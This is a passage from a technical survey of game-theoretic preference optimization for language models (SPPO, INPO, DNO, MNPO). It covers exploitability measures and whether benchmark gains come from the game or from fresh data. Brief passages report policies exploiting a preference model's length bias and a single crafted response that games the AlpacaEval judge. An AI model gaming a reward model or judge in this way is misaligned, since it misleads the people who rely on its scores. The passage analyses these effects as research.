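where w and l are the winner and loser of a pair sampled from π_t. One comparison per pair is enough, and no win rate has to be estimated. The mixture is only a reference, so the algorithm computes its log-probabilities (up to a constant that cancels) without ever sampling from it. Nash-MD, by contrast, has to sample from its mixture.

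The proof requires two independent samples from π_t, but the experiments use a knockout tournament to select each pair. For each prompt, the policy produces eight responses, and the tournament finds a winner and a loser in eleven comparisons. Four first-round matches are followed by three among their winners, three among their losers, and a final check that the overall winner beats the overall loser. This takes fewer comparisons than testing all 28 pairs, but the argument for the constant target no longer holds. In a random pair, a response that wins 60% of the time is sometimes the loser, so its targets of +η/2 and −η/2 partly cancel, but a response that usually wins the tournament almost always gets +η/2, even if it wins each comparison narrowly.

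When preferences cycle, the tournament's winner also depends on the draw. If the majority decides each match among the four responses in the example, y₃ wins the tournament when y₁ meets y₂ first, y₂ wins when y₁ meets y₃ first, and y₁ wins when it meets y₄ first. A random draw thus gives each member of the cycle the same chance of winning, whatever the sizes of the majorities.

Zhang and colleagues use a step size η of 200 and τ = 1/600, which gives μ a weight of 1/3 in the mixture. The target gap is then 100, so the winner's probability should grow by a factor of e^100 relative to the loser's. As with SPPO, the amount of training probably limits the actual step more than η does.

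When a loss is based on a gap, the policy can widen that gap by making both responses less likely, as long as the loser's probability falls further. The probability they lose then goes to other responses. SPPO was designed to avoid this weakness by giving each response its own target, which explicitly pushes the winner's probability up, but it requires estimating win rates and the normalizer.

### Direct Nash Optimization in theory

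Direct Nash Optimization (DNO), which Rosset and others proposed in 2024, fits the same gap with cross-entropy. Let d = P(y ≻ π_t) − P(y′ ≻ π_t) be the difference between two responses' win rates, and let g stand for g(y, y′; π_t). The loss is

−σ(d) log σ(g/η) − σ(−d) log σ(−g/η).

It is lowest when g = ηd, the exact step. In theory, the algorithm starts from a uniform policy, may use pairs from any source that covers the responses well enough, and returns the average of all its policies. It still needs the win rates, so Rosset and others also designed a practical version. Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, independently re-implemented this version and documented where it departs from the theory.

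In each round of the main experiments, the current policy produces five responses per prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4o, acting as the teacher, contributes a sixth and scores all six from 0 to 6 in a single query. A response with a score of at least 5 forms a training pair with any response that scores at least two points lower. A one-point gap is enough if the policy's response beats the teacher's. The policy then trains on these pairs with the DPO loss, using π_t as the reference. It also reuses pairs from the two previous rounds without rescoring them, up to 30% of the last round's pairs and 15% of those from the round before.

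### How practical DNO becomes iterated DPO

The DPO loss has the same form as the DNO loss with a target probability of 1. But win rates lie between 0 and 1, so d can't exceed 1 and the target σ(d) can't exceed 0.73. Rosset and others get around this by multiplying both d and g/η by a constant c, which leaves the exact step unchanged. With c = 10, a difference of 0.5 in win rate gives a target of σ(5) = 0.993, while a difference of 0.1 still gives only 0.73. The practical algorithm therefore keeps only pairs with a large difference and rounds their targets up to 1. What remains is

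−log σ(c g/η),

the DPO loss with c/η as its penalty weight.

Rounding from 0.993 to 1 removes the loss's minimum. The original loss is lowest at g = ηd, while the DPO loss keeps falling as g grows. At g = 0.5η, where the exact step would stop, the gradient is only 0.7% of its largest possible value, so training slows down but does not stop. The DPO loss also treats differences of 0.5 and 0.9 alike, although the exact step for the second is almost twice as large. Tsai and colleagues add that a large gap between two scores does not necessarily mean a large difference in win rate.

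The use of scores may be the more serious departure. The exact algorithm also assigns one number to each response in each round, its win rate against π_t, but cycles matter only because these numbers change as the policy changes. If the teacher scores each response on its own merits, the scores don't depend on π_t, so practical DNO keeps pushing the policy towards the highest-scoring responses and is no longer solving a game. Seeing six responses side by side may lead the teacher to score them relative to one another, which would restore some dependence on the policy. In one run by Tsai and colleagues, the average score of the teacher's own answers fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over three rounds, as one would expect if the policy's answers were improving and the scores were relative. But each round used different prompts, and the later ones may have been harder.

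Training on pairs in which the teacher's answer wins also pulls the policy towards text it would rarely have written itself. The exact step multiplies each response's existing probability, so a response with almost no probability gains almost nothing in one moderate step. In the runs with GPT-4o as the teacher, its answer won in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs. A large part of the training signal thus comes from imitating a stronger model, which does not happen in self-play.

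Practical DNO returns a single checkpoint, or saved version of the model, while the guarantee covers only the average policy. Three rounds may be too few for the last policy to drift outwards as it does in the three-group cycle. Tsai and colleagues did not test the average policy.

The methods compare as follows:

| Method | Responses used for training | Queries per prompt | Reference policy | Main approximation |
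|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPO | Several from π_t | Every pair | π_t, through small updates | Siblings stand in for the whole policy |
| SPPO | Best and worst of 5 from π_t | Every pair | π_t | Same, and log Z_t = η/2 |
| Online IPO | Two from the current policy | 1 | μ | Gradient steps instead of a full solution |
| INPO, theory | Two from π_t | 1 | Mixture of π_t and μ | Finite sample of labels |
| INPO, experiments | Best and worst of 8 from π_t | 11 | Mixture of π_t and μ | Selected pairs treated as random |
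| DNO, theory | Pairs from any source with good coverage | Enough to find both win rates | π_t | Finite sample of pairs |
| DNO, practice | High- and low-scoring responses, including the teacher's | 1, covering all six responses | π_t | Scores replace win rates, and targets become 1 |

### Several opponents

Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Multiplayer Nash Preference Optimization*, argue that training against one opponent at a time causes oscillation and covers too little of the range of human preferences. Their method, MNPO, has n players. Each player's next policy starts from the geometric mean of the other n − 1 policies and favours responses with a high average win rate against them:

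π_i^{t+1}(y) ∝ [Π_{j≠i} π_j^t(y)]^{1/(n−1)} · exp((η/(n − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} P(y ≻ π_j^t)).

If all players share the same preferences and each player's payoff is its average pairwise win rate against the others, adding players can change how training reaches the symmetric equilibrium but not the equilibrium itself. When all the opponents use the same policy, the average win rate against them equals the win rate against one of them. A policy that is a best response to n − 1 copies of itself is therefore also a best response to one copy, so the symmetric equilibrium is the ordinary two-player Nash policy.

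In the main version of MNPO, the other players are earlier versions of the same model, but they appear only as references in the log-ratios. The algorithm samples responses only from the current policy, and a preference oracle compares those samples with one another. The constant target that MNPO borrows from INPO represents win rates against π_t, and the paper's proof that this target can replace the average over all opponents considers only π_t. In effect, the policy plays one opponent while being regularized toward a weighted mixture of its earlier versions. The paper's classification supports this reading, since it lists INPO, which solves a two-player game, as a three-player method with π_t and μ as the opponents.

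A reference built from several old policies doesn't provide the varied opponents that the name suggests, but it could still make training steadier because it changes more slowly than the latest policy alone.

A second version gives each player a different reward model, for instance one for helpfulness and another for safety. These models can rank the same responses differently, so the game is no longer zero-sum, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their convergence guarantee no longer applies. Training produces one policy per reward model, each pulled towards the others through the log-ratios, and the developer has to choose between them. Both versions were trained on preferences from scalar reward models. A single scalar reward model cannot represent a cycle, although a majority vote among several could.

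### Conversations and images

Judging a conversation one reply at a time can be misleading. A tutor who asks a question may seem less helpful than one who gives the answer, but the student may learn more from the question. The natural payoff is therefore a comparison between two complete conversations.

INPO's loss is hard to apply to complete conversations because the exact step would make good conversations more likely, including the user's part in them, but the model controls only its own replies. If the user's replies are partly random, there may be no policy that produces the required distribution over conversations. Shani and others (2024) instead apply the step to each of the model's replies. They replace P(y ≻ π_t) with the probability that a conversation continued from reply y under π_t beats another conversation under π_t. Estimating this probability requires either many simulated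 continuations or a second network that predicts it, so multi-turn training reintroduces some of the complexity that SPPO and INPO avoid.

In 2026 researchers also extended preference games to diffusion models, which generate an image by removing noise in many steps. Nobody can compute the log-ratio for these models, because the probability of an image is a sum over all the sequences of steps that could have produced it. In 2023 Wallace and others had adapted DPO by replacing the log-ratio with a substitute. They add noise to a finished image and measure how much better the policy predicts that noise than the reference model does. The same substitute would fit into any of the losses above that use log-ratios, but it is an approximation based on a bound, so even a perfect fit to the loss would not reproduce the exact policy update.

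### Solving the game without training

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (September 2026) solves the game when a language model answers a prompt, without changing the model's parameters. The model produces N responses, a preference model compares them in about N² queries, and a solver finds the equilibrium of the resulting game. The system then draws its answer from that equilibrium.

For the four responses in the SPPO example, the maximal lottery assigns probability 2/7 to y₁, 2/7 to y₂, 3/7 to y₃ and 0 to y₄. Picking the response with the highest average win rate would always return y₁, which loses to y₃ 70% of the time. Near-duplicate samples also distort the lottery less than they distort selection by average win rate, because only the lottery satisfies cloning-consistency.

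This avoids most of the approximations in the training losses. There is no normalizer to estimate, and the solution doesn't depend on a learning rate or the choice of checkpoint. A KL penalty is also easy to add, because the samples come from μ and the uniform distribution over them can serve as the reference policy.

However, the lottery is unbeaten only among the sampled responses. If the model gives a certain kind of answer 1% of the time, that kind has only about a one-in-four chance of appearing among 32 samples, and the lottery can't use it otherwise. Each prompt also requires new samples and comparisons. Comparing every pair of 32 responses takes 496 queries, or 32 with the GPM, whereas a trained policy answers with a single sample.

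## Measuring how exploitable a policy is

No rival beats a Nash policy on average, so an obvious test of a trained policy is to look for a rival that beats it. The exploitability of a policy π is the margin of its most successful rival:

E(π) = max over π′ of P(π′ ≻ π) − 1/2.

Many papers use the duality gap instead. This is the highest win rate that any rival gets against π, minus the lowest win rate that π gets against any rival:

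Gap(π) = max over π₁ of P(π₁ ≻ π) − min over π₂ of P(π ≻ π₂).

If preferences are antisymmetric, the same rival produces both numbers. When it beats π with probability w, π wins with probability 1 − w, so the gap is 2w − 1, twice the exploitability of w − 1/2. The gap and the exploitability are both zero for a Nash policy and positive for any other.

In the three-group cycle, the best rival to a policy that always answers y₁ is one that always gives the response that beats y₁. This rival wins 2/3 of the time, so the policy's exploitability is 1/6 and its gap is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. In the example of five people choosing a colour, a policy that always answers red loses to blue 60% of the time, so its exploitability is 0.1 and its gap is 0.2.

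Exploitability measures how badly a policy can lose, not how much it differs from the Nash policy. In a cycle of 51% majorities, always giving the same response has an exploitability of only 0.01, although the Nash policy uses all three responses equally. Exploitability also differs from a win rate against a fixed baseline. Suppose the baseline always gives a fourth response that everyone ranks last. Always giving y₁, one of the responses in the cycle, beats this baseline every time, and so does an equal mixture of all three. But if the majorities in the cycle are 2/3, always giving y₁ has an exploitability of 1/6, while the mixture has an exploitability of 0.

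### With the KL penalty

In the regularized game, both players pay for leaving the reference policy μ, and the exploitability becomes

E_τ(π) = max over π′ of [P(π′ ≻ π) − τ KL(π′ ‖ μ)] + τ KL(π ‖ μ) − 1/2.

The regularized gap is again twice this amount. If μ is uniform over the three responses and τ = 0.1, the policy that always answers y₁ has a regularized exploitability of 0.187, compared with 0.167 without the penalty. The best rival now wins only 63% of the time, but its penalty is 0.05, while the policy's is 0.11.

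A policy can have a gap of zero in one game and not in the other. If all labelers prefer A to B, with μ uniform and τ = 0.25, the regularized Nash policy still produces B 12% of the time. Its regularized gap is zero, but a policy that always produces A beats it 56% of the time.

Papers differ in whether they include the penalty. Nan and colleagues include it, and Zhang and colleagues leave it out in the ONPO paper. Wu and colleagues, who study a multiplayer game, define the "duality gap" as the most that one player can gain by switching policies. With two players, this equals the exploitability, which is half of what other papers call the duality gap.

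A policy with a small regularized gap can also have a large ordinary one. By the bound from the section on the regularized game, a rival's margin over the regularized Nash policy is at most τ times the difference in their KL divergences from μ. If μ gives some response a probability of e⁻¹⁰⁰, a rival that always produces it has a divergence of 100. At τ = 0.008, the bound then allows a margin of up to 0.8, which is more than the largest possible margin of 0.5.

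### Why a search gives only a lower bound

Exploitability is easy to compute from a matrix of preferences. A mixture's win rate against π is an average of its responses' win rates, so the best rival can always be a single response for each prompt. With n responses, one computes each response's win rate against π and takes the largest.

A language model can produce too many responses to check them all, so an evaluator has to search for a good rival policy. Any rival's result gives a lower bound on exploitability, because the best rival does at least as well. A low result may therefore mean either that the policy is hard to beat or that the evaluator searched badly.

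A search can miss the strongest opponent, as happened in the summarization experiment of Munos and colleagues. The model trained only to beat the reference policy did worse against it than the self-play model did. Using that dedicated opponent to measure the reference policy's exploitability would have underestimated it by at least 0.048.

Noise causes the opposite error. Suppose an evaluator tests 1,000 candidate responses, each with 100 yes-or-no comparisons, and every candidate's true win rate is 1/2. The luckiest candidate will win about 66 of its 100 comparisons, which looks like an exploitability of 0.16. The evaluator can avoid this error by picking the best candidate with one set of comparisons and measuring its win rate with a new set. But Zhang and colleagues calculate that estimating even one response's win rate to within 0.1 takes more than 100 queries.

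Exploitability also assumes that both players draw their responses independently, so the rival must not see the policy's answer before replying. In the three-group cycle, a rival that sees the answer can always choose the response that beats it and win 2/3 of the time, even against the Nash policy.

The penalty makes the search easier when it is strong. The exact solution of the RLHF objective turns the maximum in E_τ into

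τ log Σ μ(y) exp(P(y ≻ π)/τ),

and one can estimate the sum by sampling from μ, without training a rival. At τ = 0.25, the exponential lies between 1 and about 55, so a few hundred samples give a reasonable estimate if their win rates are accurate. At τ = 0.008 it can reach e¹²⁵, and the sum may depend almost entirely on responses too rare to appear in any sample.

### Finding a rival

One option is to train an adversary against a frozen π. The evaluator runs ordinary reinforcement learning with each response's win rate against π as the reward, then measures the adversary's win rate on new prompts. Up to sampling error, that win rate is a lower bound on π's exploitability. The bound still holds if the adversary was trained with a KL penalty, but it may be looser because the penalty can keep the adversary away from stronger responses.

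The adversary can learn only from responses it samples. In Nan and colleagues' game, INPO almost never samples the opponents that would expose its weaknesses. An adversary that starts from the same model and explores the same way would probably miss them too, and the evaluator would report a gap near zero.

Another option is to draw N candidate responses to each prompt, estimate each one's win rate against π and keep the best. This needs no training and gives a lower bound for each prompt. But if only one sample in a thousand clearly beats the policy, it takes about 3,000 samples to have a 95% chance of finding one. At 100 comparisons per candidate, that is 300,000 queries for one prompt. Plotting the result against N helps, since a curve that is still rising shows that the search is incomplete. A flat curve is weaker evidence that the search is complete, because a better response may be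 rarer still.

Developers with several models or checkpoints can compare every pair and solve the resulting game as a linear program. This gives each policy's exact exploitability within the pool, apart from sampling error, and a lower bound on its exploitability in general. They can then train an adversary against the pool's equilibrium mixture, add it to the pool and solve the game again. Game theorists call this the double oracle method.

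A matrix of average win rates can miss a rival that combines members of the pool. Suppose one model beats π 70% of the time on coding prompts and 30% on writing prompts, and another does the reverse. If the prompts are split evenly between coding and writing, each model wins 50% overall and π looks unbeatable. But a rival that uses the first model for coding and the second for writing wins 70% of the time, so π's exploitability is at least 0.2.

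### What experiments have measured

The papers on ONPO and MNPO define a duality gap and prove bounds on it, but their main experiments report benchmark scores. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) also reports benchmark scores. It proposes Best-of-Nash, a method that solves the game among N sampled responses. With 64 samples, the method raised an 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against the reference summaries in TL;DR from 62.9% to 73.5%. Hosseini and colleagues take the steady rise with N as confirmation that more samples bring the policy closer to the equilibrium. But picking the best of N samples by a scalar reward can also raise the win rate against fixed summaries, so this result doesn't measure the duality gap.

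Some published comparisons do give lower bounds on exploitability, because any policy that loses to another is exploitable. Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, trained small summarization models with Nash-MD and with a more cautious method, then had three outside language models judge the responses to 1,000 prompts. Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026), in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, compared an NLHF policy with one trained to give responses on which several preference models agree. The table also includes two results from Munos and colleagues' summarization experiment.

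| Policy | Rival | Judge | Rival's win rate | Exploitability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF (Munos and colleagues) | Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | PaLM 2 Large | 59.8% | 0.10 |
| Self-play (Munos and colleagues) | Nash-MD, β = 0.125 | PaLM 2 Large | 59.2% | 0.09 |
| Nash-MD (Ahmed and colleagues) | Cautious policy | Nemotron-3 | 73.2% | 0.23 |
| Nash-MD (Ahmed and colleagues) | Cautious policy | DeepSeek-R1 | 70.8% | 0.21 |
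| Nash-MD (Ahmed and colleagues) | Cautious policy | Gemma-4 | 61.5% | 0.12 |
| NLHF (Formenti and colleagues) | Policy trained for agreement | Synthetic oracle | 54.9% | 0.05 |

The estimates carry sampling errors of a few percentage points. None of these rivals was trained specifically to beat the policy in its row, so the true values may be much higher. The judges also differ from the preference models used in training, so the table shows only that the policies could be beaten under a different judge, not that the algorithms failed to solve their own games.

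### An upper bound from coverage

An upper bound has to account for every response that a rival could give. Hosseini and colleagues prove one for Best-of-Nash that depends on two quantities. One is ε, the root-mean-square error of the learned preference probabilities on pairs drawn from μ. The other is a coverage coefficient C, the largest value that the average of π(y)/μ(y) over responses from π can take for any policy π. If N is at least 4C log(2/ε), the gap under the true preferences is at most

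3εC.

Coverage matters because ε weights the error on each pair of responses by how often μ produces that pair. A rival policy can specialize in a rare response on which the preference model is badly wrong, even though that error hardly affects ε. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the learned and true win rates of one policy against another differ by at most ε times the square root of the product of their coverage values.

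A policy that always gives the response y has a coverage value of 1/μ(y), so C is one divided by the probability of the least likely response. With ε = 0.05, the bound is below 1, the largest possible gap, only if every possible response has a probability of at least 15%. For a language model, C is astronomically large, so the bound gives no information about how exploitable the policy is.

A tighter proof could not eliminate the problem entirely, because Hosseini and colleagues also construct cases with small ε in which no method can guarantee a gap below εC/(2√2). Suppose y₁ narrowly beats every other response in the learned model. In one possible world y₁'s true lead over y₂ is larger, and in another y₂ narrowly beats y₁. Both worlds fit the learned model equally well, so the best policy splits its probability between the two responses, and it remains exploitable in either world.

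Limiting which rivals are considered gives a useful bound. If neither the policy nor the rival makes any response more than ten times as likely as μ does, the policy's learned and true win rates against the rival differ by at most 10ε, or 0.1 when ε = 0.01. The bound doesn't apply to rivals that exceed this limit, and RLHF and NLHF can both move a policy well beyond the limit.

### Policies that allow for errors

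If every learned probability is within δ of the true one, the learned game's Nash policy has a true exploitability of at most δ, because no rival's win rate against it can differ by more than δ between the two games. This holds however much the errors change the equilibrium. Suppose that in the learned game y₁ beats y₂ by a margin of 0.03, y₂ beats y₃ by 0.30, and y₃ beats y₁ by 0.30. The maximal lottery then gives y₁ and y₂ 48% each and y₃ 5%. If y₂ in fact beats y₁ by 0.03, y₂ is the Condorcet winner and the correct lottery always picks it, but the learned lottery loses to y₂ by only 0.029.

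Ahmed and colleagues consider larger errors. They let an adversary choose both the rival policy and the preference probabilities, and train a policy to do as well as possible in the worst case. A budget ρ limits the KL divergence between the altered probabilities and the learned ones, summed over all pairs. A budget of 0.2 is enough to change one pair from 50–50 to 80–20.

They tested this on 60 games like the example above, each a three-response cycle with one narrow margin and two wide ones. At ρ = 0.2, the ordinary Nash policy's worst-case value was about 0.032 below the best achievable, while the cautious policy's was within 0.0014 of it. But a cautious policy trained for a budget of 0.4 did worse than the ordinary one on all 60 games when the adversary's budget was only 0.05.

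Ahmed and colleagues designed the games to let the adversary reverse only the narrow margin. But reducing a 75% majority to a tie requires a ρ of only 0.14, so at ρ = 0.2 the adversary can reverse some of the wide margins too. Their convergence theorem also gives no guarantee here, because unless a further condition holds, it allows an error of at least ρ/(4τ). At the settings they used, that is 1, the whole range of a win rate. They acknowledge that the experiments don't verify their guarantees.

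In the summarization test, the cautious policy beat Nash-MD in five of six comparisons and roughly tied in the sixth. Only 1.4% of triples were cyclic under the preference model used for training, so the test mostly measures how well the policies perform under a new judge rather than how well they handle cycles.

### Exploitable according to whom

A policy's exploitability under a learned preference model can be higher or lower than its exploitability under human judgment. An adversary trained on the learned model may find a response that the model overrates and people dislike, or miss one that people would prefer but the model underrates. In Munos and colleagues' experiment, the self-play policy clearly beat the RLHF policy under the training preference model but lost slightly when PaLM 2 was the judge. Someone relying on the training model would have concluded that the self-play policy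 could heavily exploit the RLHF policy.

To measure exploitability under human judgment, one can train the adversary on the learned preference model and then ask people to compare its responses with the policy's. The adversary's win rate with people is a lower bound on this exploitability, whatever objective it was trained on. If people prefer the policy's responses, the adversary has exposed a flaw in the preference model, but a different adversary may still beat the policy.

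*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025) describes a similar search against scalar reward models. The adversaries found different weaknesses in each reward model, and attacks on one mostly failed against others. A second, independently trained preference model should therefore catch many of an adversary's false wins with little extra compute. It may share some of the first model's mistakes, especially if both were trained on the same data.

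Formenti and colleagues use disagreement between preference models to decide which comparisons people should check. They trained five models on separate sets of prompts and measured the variance of the models' predictions for each comparison. A language model, standing in for human judges, supplied the correct answers. The average of the five predictions was correct for 92% of the comparisons with the least disagreement and 59% of those with the most. A mistaken prediction had a higher variance than a correct one about two thirds of the time, so disagreement is a useful but unreliable sign of error.

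They then trained two policies to search for such comparisons. The Leader aims for a response on which the models agree whatever the alternative, and the Follower sees that response and aims for an alternative that makes them disagree. This is a Stackelberg game, in which one player moves first and the other reacts. Letting the Follower see the Leader's response would invalidate a measurement of exploitability, but the aim here is to find the preference models' errors.

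After training, 9.6% of the pairs both showed high disagreement and contradicted the oracle, up from 4.4% for the untrained policies. The share of all pairs on which the models were wrong fell from 34.3% to 19.4%. The training therefore made errors easier to detect without making them more common, which helps if people can check only a few comparisons. But those comparisons would give a biased estimate of the adversary's win rate, because they over-represent the models' mistakes. To estimate the win rate without this bias, an evaluator must use a random sample or weight the comparisons to correct for how likely each was to be chosen.

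## Whether the gains come from the game or from fresh data

Models trained by self-play usually score higher on benchmarks than the models they started from. This may be because the game is a better objective than a reward, or because self-play changes the training data. The policy learns from its own current responses over several rounds, often with a strong model as the judge and sometimes with that model's answers to imitate. Iterative DPO, which repeats ordinary DPO on new samples in each round, can provide all of this without a game.

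### What each explanation predicts

If the gains come from fresh data, iterative DPO should gain about as much as a game-based method with the same prompts, sampling procedure and source of preferences. If they come from the game, the game-based method should do better, especially on prompts where preferences cycle. Its lead should mostly vanish where a single reward describes the preferences, because the response with the highest reward is then also optimal in the game.

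A lead over iterative DPO doesn't by itself show that the game is responsible, because the losses also differ in shape. DPO's loss keeps falling as the gap between winner and loser grows, while the squared losses of SPPO and INPO have a finite target. A finite target could make training steadier even if no preferences cycle.

Most of the evidence comes from AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts on which a judge model compares each response with a fixed reference answer from another model. Judges tend to prefer long answers, so papers usually report a length-controlled win rate, which uses a regression to remove the effect of length. A win rate against a fixed answer doesn't measure exploitability, so it is a poor test of whether a policy has solved the game. In the example of five people choosing a colour, blue is the Condorcet winner, but if the reference answer is green, blue wins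 60% of the time and red wins every time. The theory therefore doesn't predict that solving the game gives the highest AlpacaEval score.

### Comparisons with DPO

The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0, in percent.

| Method | Starting model | Source of preferences | Judge | Before training | DPO | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | PairRM, a preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 17.1 | 22.3 | 28.5 |
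| INPO | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Reward model | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0 | 28.3 | 37.6 |
| INPO | Fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | Preference model | GPT-4 Turbo | 16.0 | 28.5 | 42.6 |
| MNPO | Gemma-2-9B-it | ArmoRM, a reward model | GPT-5-mini | 50.2 | 54.4 | 57.3 |

The SPPO and INPO scores date from 2024, and far stronger models have since replaced the ones in the table, so only the differences between methods still matter. Scores from different rows cannot be compared when the judges differ.

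Wu and colleagues compared SPPO with three rounds of iterative DPO, which they ran with the same prompts and preference model. On AlpacaEval, SPPO finished 6.2 points ahead, or 4.3 points ahead of DPO's best round. They also tested a public model that Snorkel AI had trained using iterative DPO with the same starting model, prompts and preference model. Its length-adjusted win rate was 26.4%, so its gain over the starting model was 81% of SPPO's. Its raw win rate was 30.2% against SPPO's 31.0%, though the Snorkel model's responses were about a quarter longer. On Arena-Hard, SPPO led by 23.3% to 20.7%. Most of SPPO's advantage over DPO on AlpacaEval thus depends on which DPO run it is compared with.

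When Wu and colleagues estimated each response's win rate from two samples instead of five in the SPPO experiments, the final score was 28.3% instead of 28.5%. They still used all five samples to choose the training pair, but if the gain came from following the game's update closely, better estimates of the payoff should have helped more.

They also used PairRM, the preference model from training, to compare the finished policies. SPPO and iterative IPO both beat DPO in every round, as the game explanation predicts, but IPO beat SPPO in the last round. Wu and colleagues suggest that IPO exploited PairRM's bias towards long responses, which may well be right. However, SPPO was trying to solve the game defined by PairRM's preferences, including that bias. The final SPPO policy loses to IPO in that game, so it can't have reached the equilibrium, and its better scores with GPT-4 as the judge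 must have another explanation.

SPPO preserved other abilities better than DPO. After three rounds, accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems had fallen from 41.9% to 32.3% with DPO, but was 42.7% with SPPO. This fits the idea that SPPO's loss trains more steadily. The difference has little to do with conflicting preferences, because these problems have one correct answer.

### What INPO gains without cycles

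The INPO experiments come closest to separating the effect of the game from that of the loss, because they compare iterative DPO with INPO using each of two sources of preferences, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a preference model. INPO beat DPO by 14.1 points with the preference model and by 9.3 points with the reward model, which can't produce cycles. About two thirds of INPO's lead therefore appears when there are no cycles for the game to handle.

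The rest of the lead doesn't clearly come from the game, because the preference model may simply have been a more accurate judge than the reward model. Replacing the reward model with the preference model raised INPO's score by 5.0 points and DPO's by only 0.2, as one would expect if DPO can't use the additional information about cycles. But on Arena-Hard, the same change raised DPO's score by 5.4 points and INPO's by only 3.1.

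Tuning is another possible reason for INPO's lead. The experiments searched over five step sizes for INPO, while the DPO and SPPO baselines followed published code. SPPO scored 32.8% in the INPO experiments but 38.5% in the later ONPO experiments, which used the same starting model, preference model and judge. This 5.7-point difference for one method in nominally the same setting is larger than many of the differences between methods.

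The MNPO comparison gives even less evidence about cycles, since all the preferences in that row came from a scalar reward model. Wu and colleagues trained DPO with a standard library. If they ran a single round on fixed data, MNPO's 2.9-point lead over DPO includes the benefit of two more rounds with fresh samples. INPO is the better baseline, and it scored 56.1%, only 1.2 points below MNPO. Adding old policies to the reference raised the score from 54.3% with two "players" to 57.3% with three and 57.4% with four. Since the preferences had no cycles, this was most likely because the reference changed more slowly.

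### The DNO re-implementation

The practical version of DNO is a form of iterative DPO, so its results can show which parts of the data procedure matter but not what a game adds. In their largest run, Rosset and others trained a 7-billion-parameter model to a length-controlled win rate of 33% against GPT-4 Turbo, which also supplied the ratings and the teacher's answers. In a smaller run, three rounds of DNO reached a raw win rate of 25%, compared with 18% for offline DPO, which trains on a fixed dataset.

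In 2024, Tsai and colleagues repeated the procedure on two other models. They used the UltraFeedback prompts, a third in each round. GPT-4o was the teacher and judge, and also wrote the reference answers for the scores below.

| | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 31.7% | 6.8% |
| Fine-tuning on top-rated answers | 33.7% | 5.4% |
| Offline DPO | 37.0% | 7.1% |
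| DNO, round 1 | 39.0% | 9.9% |
| DNO, round 2 | 41.6% | 13.6% |
| DNO, round 3 | 45.3% | 18.4% |
| Larger model from the same family | 41.4% | 23.1% |

The steady rise over three rounds is consistent with fresh samples helping, but offline DPO differed from DNO in more than the freshness of its data. Offline DPO trained on responses from a pool of older models, rated by GPT-4, whereas DNO used ratings and answers from GPT-4o.

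Tsai and colleagues then changed one part of the procedure at a time, using Llama and a separate set of runs:

| Variant | Length-controlled win rate | Raw win rate | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9% | 41.8% | 5,324 |
| No teacher answers | 37.0% | 40.9% | 2,648 |
| Teacher's answer always counts as the winner | 35.2% | 42.0% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs that the teacher wins | 38.0% | 38.6% | 4,802 |
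| No replay of older pairs | 35.0% | 41.6% | 2,489 |

The variant without replay started from a different checkpoint and scored 9.9 points below the full procedure run from that checkpoint. The other changes lowered the score by between 5.9 and 8.7 points.

Without the teacher's answers, three rounds of training on fresh samples scored the same 37.0% as offline DPO. This counts against the simplest fresh-data explanation, that sampling from the current policy is enough. It also suggests that more than half of DNO's gain over the starting model came from having GPT-4o's answers among the candidates. The comparison isn't clean, because the two runs had different data and training budgets. Tsai and colleagues name two controls they didn't run: offline DPO with the same budget, and on the pairs from DNO's first round. The second would show whether resampling in later rounds adds anything to one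 round of good data.

The replay result also fits poorly with that explanation, since replayed pairs are stale by definition. Tsai and colleagues suggest that once a policy stops seeing old pairs, it may return to behavior that earlier rounds penalized. This resembles the forgetting that makes self-play cycle, but they measured only total scores, so there is no direct evidence that it happens here.

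The number of samples per prompt made little difference. Scores ranged from 43.9% to 46.0% for one, three, five and seven samples, with no trend. With one sample, the policy had no second response of its own to be compared with, so every training pair set its answer against GPT-4o's. That run scored 44.9%, slightly more than the full procedure, with a tenth as many pairs. DNO's gains therefore did not require comparisons between the policy's own samples.

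All these differences are uncertain. The raw win rates in the table differ by at most 3.4 points, and three of the four variants are within a point of the full procedure. Most of the apparent benefit therefore comes from the length adjustment, which nobody has validated for responses as long as these. Each result also comes from a single training run. Tsai and colleagues ran the standard settings of five samples and a two-point rating margin three times in different parts of the study, and the scores were 45.3%, 43.9% and 37.7%. The lowest came from separate code with a limit on training steps, but the range is about as large as the effects in the table. The runs with rating margins from one to five used the same separate code and differed by at most 2.4 points.

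The study also includes SPPO and online DPO, a version of DPO that collects new pairs throughout training. SPPO scored 31.3% and online DPO 29.9%, both below the untrained model's 31.7%. Tsai and colleagues draw no conclusion from this because they tried only two learning rates for each method. Their caution was sensible, since switching between those learning rates changed win rates by 5 to 10 points in their experiments.

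### Judges that resemble the teacher

When the same model teaches and judges, a student can raise its score by imitating the teacher's style. Tsai and colleagues cite Li and others (2026), who measured how much judges favor students trained on data from a related model. The average effect was about 24% when the judge and the data generator were the same model and 3% to 9% when they were only from the same family. These figures come from other settings, so one can't simply subtract them from DNO's scores.

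Replacing GPT-4o as the rater is a partial check. Llama 3.1 8B kept 62% of its gain when Llama 3.1 70B rated the responses, and Mistral 7B kept 82% when Mistral Large did. The smaller gains could be due to worse ratings or to less resemblance to the judge. GPT-4o still judged the final models, and Tsai and colleagues have no record of which model wrote the teacher's answers in these runs.

Length is a further concern, since Mistral's average response grew from 1,375 characters to 7,506 over three rounds. The length-controlled score is meant to correct for this, but it is not hard to game. Zheng and others (2025) got 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0 with one specially constructed response that ignored the prompt. That doesn't show that any of these models got its score this way, but a high score on this benchmark is only evidence of what the judge prefers.

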